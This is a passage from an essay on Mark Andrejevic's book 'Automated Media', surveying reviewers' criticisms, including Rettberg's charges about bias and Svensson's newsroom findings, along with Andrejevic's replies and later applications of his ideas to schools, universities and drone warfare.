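The argument has weak points. A model trained on a man's letters could reproduce his contradictions, so it needn't be more consistent than he was. Andrejevic could answer that copying contradictions is different from having an unconscious, but then his argument depends on the psychoanalytic premise. Kurzweil's phrase can also be read more plainly, as saying that his father would have changed if he had lived on for decades, while a model of him as he was would not.

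Language matters because people often discover what they want while trying to say it. Tolonen and colleagues describe the book's example of an automated dating service. It estimates that a user feels lonely, suggests a partner, arranges an interesting place to meet and handles some of the tedious messages. A traditional matchmaker did much of this too, but usually for people who knew they were looking, whereas the service acts before the user has put the loneliness into words, or perhaps felt it. If both people use it, the service automates part of the courtship, and neither person has to deal with the other's expectations. The chapter also discusses sex robots, which remove the other person altogether.

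Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, has imagined technology that sends thoughts directly from one mind to another. Andrejevic objects that this is the fantasy of "a thought that allows for no external participation in its formation" (p. 134, quoted in Matthews). In conversation, a friend's question may make the speaker realise that an idea was vague or wrong, whereas a directly transmitted thought would arrive finished. Svensson reports an earlier example from the book, Nicholas Negroponte's prediction that people will one day swallow a pill and know all of Shakespeare. They would know the plays without the experience of reading them, such as getting bored or changing their minds about Hamlet.

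In his reply to Rettberg, Andrejevic says that Alenka Zupančič influenced the entire final chapter. Zupančič is a Slovenian philosopher whose *What Is Sex?* (2017) develops the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's remark that there is no sexual relation. Lacan meant that no formula exists by which two people would complete each other. For Zupančič, this is true of all couples and is part of the reason people have to work out their relationships at all. A perfect dating service would supply the missing formula. Andrejevic extends the idea from couples to knowledge, relying on Zupančič for the claim that data and the world can never fit each other perfectly either.

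### Without the psychoanalysis

A reader who rejects this premise need not accept the book's strongest conclusion about the subject. Kurzweil could say that a gap in a model of his father is just missing information, and Andrejevic would have no proof that a complete model couldn't be a person.

Andrejevic's point about chess does not depend on a theory of the unconscious. In the opening pages, he remarks that people seldom ask whether a chess program "wants" to beat them, or gets bored with opponents it can beat so easily. A reader can draw the more modest conclusion that calculating how to reach a goal is different from having one. A service that acts before its users know what they want must therefore get its goal from somewhere else, usually from the company that runs it, which may care more about subscriptions than about whether two people like each other.

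The example doesn't show that no machine could ever want anything. It also isn't always bad for a machine to act first, and few people mind a thermostat that warms the house before they feel cold. People lose more when the machine acts on a desire that involves someone else. Andrejevic lists letting the other player win among the things chess programs leave out. A parent who loses to a child on purpose has to notice that the child needs a win today and that finding out would spoil it for her. A programmer can make the software play badly, but the parent still has to know when to use that setting.

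## How reviewers received the book and how Andrejevic replied

### The dispute with Jill Walker Rettberg

Jill Walker Rettberg (2020), reviewing the book for the journal *Convergence*, made the most serious charges against *Automated Media*. Rettberg, who studies digital culture at the University of Bergen in Norway, sent Andrejevic a link to her review on Twitter. He thought she had misread the book and that Twitter was a poor place to discuss it, so he asked the journal to publish a response. Rettberg supported the request. The editors said their policy didn't allow it but agreed to promote his response on social media. He posted it on his blog on 25 February 2020.

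Matthews and Andrejevic both describe her case, Andrejevic as an interested party. According to Matthews, she objected that the book leaves out a large and well-established literature on biased data and biased automated decisions. Andrejevic reports two further charges: that he failed to see that total knowledge is a fantasy, and that he failed because he had not engaged with feminist and intersectional theory. (Intersectional theory studies how race, sex, class and other categories combine in the way people are treated.)

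Andrejevic is clearly right that his book treats total knowledge as a fantasy. He quotes Rettberg as objecting that "there being no gap between data and reality" is only a fantasy, and replies that the book argues this almost word for word. He can cite many pages on which he calls the ambition a fantasy or an impossibility. Other readers understood this, including Svensson, who is sceptical about much of the book but calls its treatment of the fantasy "very illuminating".

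A reader could still misread Andrejevic, because he sometimes states the promoters' hopes in their own confident tone. On page 2, in a sentence that Data Smart Schools quotes, he writes, "Finally, all can be known: no more doubts about human or natural risks". Out of context, this could pass for his own belief. On page 114, where he calls the view from everywhere a fantasy, he also writes that "the owners of the platform will rule the world", and there he seems to be speaking for himself.

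The two statements on page 114 are compatible only if a company can gain power from data that are incomplete or wrong. Andrejevic shows how this could happen with the example of emotion detection, which can predict a purchase even when it mislabels an expression. Rettberg had pointed out that such software doesn't measure actual emotion. Andrejevic agrees, but calls the emotion a "vanishing mediator", a link that drops out once it has connected facial expressions with purchases, so the company could rename the emotion "category 7" and sell just as much.

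This is a good answer to anyone who expects the practice to stop once researchers expose the error. But the correlation can fail too, and it may fail for some people more than others. Suppose the developers tested the software mostly on one group of customers, and it misreads the faces of another. If a shop uses it to decide whom its guards watch, the guards will follow innocent people from the second group around the store. The research on discrimination that Rettberg wanted him to discuss is therefore directly relevant to his example.

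Andrejevic's reply on bias only partly succeeds. He says that Rettberg took every mention of "bias" to mean unfairness to particular groups, when he was writing about what follows from the choice to automate at all. Matthews reads the book the same way Andrejevic does. But Tolonen and colleagues explain the distinction correctly and still complain that he largely ignores recent research on the inequality that AI produces, so the charge of neglect doesn't depend on confusing the two meanings. Andrejevic also concedes that there is room to develop the connection between the two kinds of bias.

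The two are more closely connected than he suggests when he says they often overlap. Organisations seldom automate for everyone. A bank might give its wealthy customers a personal adviser and leave everyone else to its software. Even if the software treats all its users alike, the bank has already decided whose circumstances deserve a person's attention. Andrejevic's distinction still holds in this example, but anyone studying the choice to automate also has to ask which people an organisation automates for.

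The literature on discrimination has also been politically useful. The criticism that preceded Santa Cruz's ban on predictive policing was about race. A council member who wants to stop a program can probably win more votes by showing that it sends police to the wrong neighbourhoods than by arguing that it replaces comprehension with correlation.

Andrejevic replies to the charge about feminist theory by pointing to Zupančič's influence on the book. He quotes her view that feminism "breaks precisely this unity of the world", a unity she says rests on suppression and exclusion. This shows that he drew on feminist thought, but it doesn't answer the point about intersectional theory. The gap Zupančič describes is present in every subject, while intersectional researchers ask why the police stop one person more often than another. Feminist writers on science had also reached his conclusion about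 framelessness through different arguments. In 1988 Donna Haraway criticised the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere and asked whose viewpoint was passing for no viewpoint, a question that would have suited a chapter on who owns the sensors.

### Is the cascade inevitable?

Svensson couldn't always tell whether Andrejevic was warning about what might happen or describing what already had. He decided it was description, partly because Andrejevic declines to end on a hopeful note (p. 164), and objected that a description needs more empirical support. He also found the cascade metaphor "somewhat deterministic". It reminded him of the anti-drug campaigns of his schooldays, in which one puff of marijuana led to heroin.

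The comparison is funny but a little unfair. A slippery-slope argument is as good as the mechanism that connects its steps, and Andrejevic has a mechanism for the first step, because data pile up faster than staff can read them. Svensson mainly doubts the later step, from automated processing to automated decisions, where the mechanism is weaker. Andrejevic could answer that he wrote of "tendencies and trajectories", which can stall. Then only evidence about organisations can settle how strong the tendency is. A researcher could follow fifty employers that use software to sort applications and count how many still leave the hiring to a manager ten years later.

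Commercial interests have worked against surveillance in at least one case. In *Death by Data*, an article on computerised warfare, Fitzgerald (2025) recounts that American airlines responded to the wave of hijackings in the late 1960s by lobbying against passenger screening, because they expected queues and irritation to reduce sales. Screening came only after the hijackings continued and turned deadly. This counts against any simple rule that companies always want to watch their customers more closely. It is less of a problem for Andrejevic's account of automated monitoring, because the airlines objected to the inconvenience of screening, and a sensor that nobody notices causes no queue.

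Svensson challenges the book more directly with his own research in a newsroom. When the newsroom automated tasks that journalists used to do, he saw no evident bias against social processes, and negotiation and deliberation played a central part. He cites other studies of journalism with similar findings, and concludes that automation takes skills away but also creates new, "hybrid" forms of social life. He grants that journalism may not be representative of other institutions.

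Andrejevic could accept all this and still object that editors might argue for weeks about what a home page should favour, then let software rank thousands of stories without any further deliberation about the news itself. Svensson could reply that arguing about priorities is itself editorial judgement, and perhaps more open than when one editor chose the front page by instinct. To decide between them, a researcher would have to return to the newsroom a few years later and see whether the journalists still questioned the rankings or had stopped noticing them.

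Editors are also well placed to object, because they can appeal to professional standards and their employer needs their cooperation. A warehouse worker whose shifts come from a scheduling program may have no meeting at which to object. Svensson's findings show that automation can leave room for deliberation, but they probably come from one of the workplaces where that is easiest.

### The line between people and machines

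Svensson counts both human and non-human "actors" among those who negotiated in the newsroom. Andrejevic is wary of such language. Tolonen and colleagues notice that Andrejevic's argument seems to lead towards posthumanism, theories that reject a sharp boundary between people and machines, but he stops just short of it, at a point they find somewhat artificial. They explain that he doesn't expect machines to surpass humanity and worries instead about people who hand much of their social and political activity to machines.

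He gave a fuller reason for the boundary in *Springs of Action*, a December 2020 blog post about the geographer Louise Amoore's book *Cloud Ethics*. Amoore took the phrase "springs of action" from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who discussed machine learning with Alan Turing on the BBC. Braithwaite used it for the appetites, desires and instincts that make a person attend to one thing and not another. He said that a machine can correct itself in response to some feature of its surroundings, but that it would seem to need "something corresponding to a set of appetites" to vary its attention as people do.

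Amoore applies the phrase to a surgeon and a surgical robot that together arrive at the best incision. Andrejevic objects that this treats a motive as a result. Something must have made the surgeon and the robot look for a good place to cut before they made the incision. If a theory describes only what the pair does, it leaves out the surgeon's desire for the patient to recover.

This gives him a principled reason to stop where he does, although it doesn't make the boundary permanent. Braithwaite described what a machine would need and left open the possibility that someone might build one. Andrejevic's point works best as a demand that anyone who describes people and machines as partners say where the partnership's goals come from. In Svensson's newsroom, the journalists and the publisher, but not the software, could explain this.

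### Is there any way out?

Tolonen and colleagues found little room in the book for resistance. They compare Andrejevic to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist whom critics often accuse of technological determinism, and say that technology easily comes across in the book as an independent force that shapes society. They think the examples form such a dense dystopian story that a reader feels powerless. They report that Andrejevic says near the end that the battle is already lost and that changing the toxic media environment would probably take a catastrophe. They quote Wittgenstein's remark that philosophical diseases come from a one-sided diet, in which people feed their thinking with only one kind of example.

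They would have liked him to discuss how residents and planners could influence the monitoring of a smart city, or what public spaces without commercial platforms might look like. A council that buys traffic sensors, for instance, could own the data or require the supplier to delete it after a day.

Andrejevic defends his pessimism early in the book. He admits that his diagnosis may dampen hopes for change, "but denying it renders change impossible" (p. 21, quoted by Matthews). Matthews takes him to want a complete rethink of media systems, and concludes that societies need a democratic conversation about what to hand over to machines. According to Tolonen and colleagues, Andrejevic suggests in the last chapter that people can resist automation because they are creatures of language, who make meaning and do not merely respond. That may be true, but it gives city planners no practical guidance.

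Andrejevic was more concrete in a dispute about universities. In a July 2020 post, he promised to resist what he called the commercial platforming of higher education, though he admitted he wasn't optimistic. Another academic, Alex Burns, had written about a despairing tweet of his. Andrejevic answered that humanities education becomes elitist when only the rich can afford it, and that the remedy is to open it to everyone who is interested. He denied being nostalgic, saying that the university he had in mind had never fully existed.

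In the same post he insisted that he was criticising commercialisation, not technological innovation, and that using technology constructively is different from merging with the technology industry. This partly answers the comparison with McLuhan, because owners can make different choices. But it is in tension with the bias of automation, which is supposed to follow from the decision to automate in a given setting. If a public university wrote its own course software, no company would profit from the students' data, yet teachers might still have to divide their courses into standard units. Tolonen and colleagues ask whether the problem is technology itself or the way people use it, and Andrejevic's post answers only the part of that question that concerns profit.

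### What reviewers valued

Tolonen and colleagues also call the core of the book a sound and timely critique of power. They praise Andrejevic for asking who benefits from data collection and who decides what to collect, and for wanting to hold the designers and owners of interactive services responsible. They also think he exposes practices that create inequality. This is consistent with their complaint that he neglects research on inequality, because a writer can show who holds power without examining who suffers most from it.

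Svensson found some of the arguments "extremely useful" for criticising AI, including the analysis of total capture. According to Andrejevic, Rettberg thought this analysis was missing.

Matthews is the most favourable of the three. He values the way Andrejevic combines technology with politics, which he thinks technologists and politicians seldom do, and he recommends the framework to readers well outside media studies. Matthews works in "postdigital" research, which studies digital and non-digital life together and tries to connect distant disciplines, such as biology and computing. His main reservation is that he wants researchers to widen their frames, though he agrees that a view without a frame would be a kind of tyranny. The two views are compatible because a wider frame still leaves things out. A study of school software, for example, could cover test scores, the supplier's contracts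 and the pupils' home lives without covering everything.

The reviewer wrote in January 2022, and he illustrates the argument with the pandemic and Facebook's plans for a metaverse. Both came after the book, so these applications are his own, but they show why the book seemed timely to him. Andrejevic had written on page 108 that educational institutions "embrace Facebook and Google as if they were public utilities". A few months after publication, schools in many countries closed their buildings and came to depend on commercial platforms to teach.

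### Later uses

A Data Smart Schools post was an early application of the book to schools. It takes up Andrejevic's remark that human subjects, teachers among them, "threaten to gum up the works" of an automated society (p. 2). The post adds that teachers have to let go of old expectations so that pupils can develop. A boy who was disruptive at nine may be a different pupil at eleven, and a new teacher who hasn't seen his file will find that out sooner. The post also corrects a possible misreading of Andrejevic by pointing out that automation never completely removes a task from its context, because the designers' motives shape the new version.

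Andrejevic extended the argument to academic research in the July post. Universities measure an article's "impact" by how often people cite, share or mention it, which doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. He describes how citations feed rankings and rankings bring in student fees, so the measure can earn money whether or not it reflects good research. The citation count plays much the same role here as the emotion label does in advertising. He recalls two friends who began to study copyright when hardly anyone in their field did. An algorithm that recommended topics based on past citations would not have suggested copyright, yet they built successful careers on the work.

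Fitzgerald applies Andrejevic's concept of pre-emption to war. The citation, "Andrejevic, 2019", could refer to either the book or *Automating Surveillance*, since both use the concept. American forces in Afghanistan used phone metadata, collected by equipment mounted on drones, to locate people on a kill list. Fitzgerald cites a leaked Pentagon report that nearly 90% of the people killed in one five-month period were not the targets. An advertiser doesn't need to know whether a customer is really sad, as long as the customer buys, but a drone strike that locates its target by phone can kill the wrong person if someone else is holding it.

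The article also bears on Svensson's finding that people remain involved. Fitzgerald argues that human oversight of such systems is often an illusion, because they work faster than people can think and on a scale that no one can follow. An analyst in an Israeli unit that used an AI-driven targeting system in Gaza compared the work to a factory. Staff felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced, and the analyst said there was "no time to delve deep into the target". People were also involved in Svensson's newsroom, but the journalists there had time to argue.
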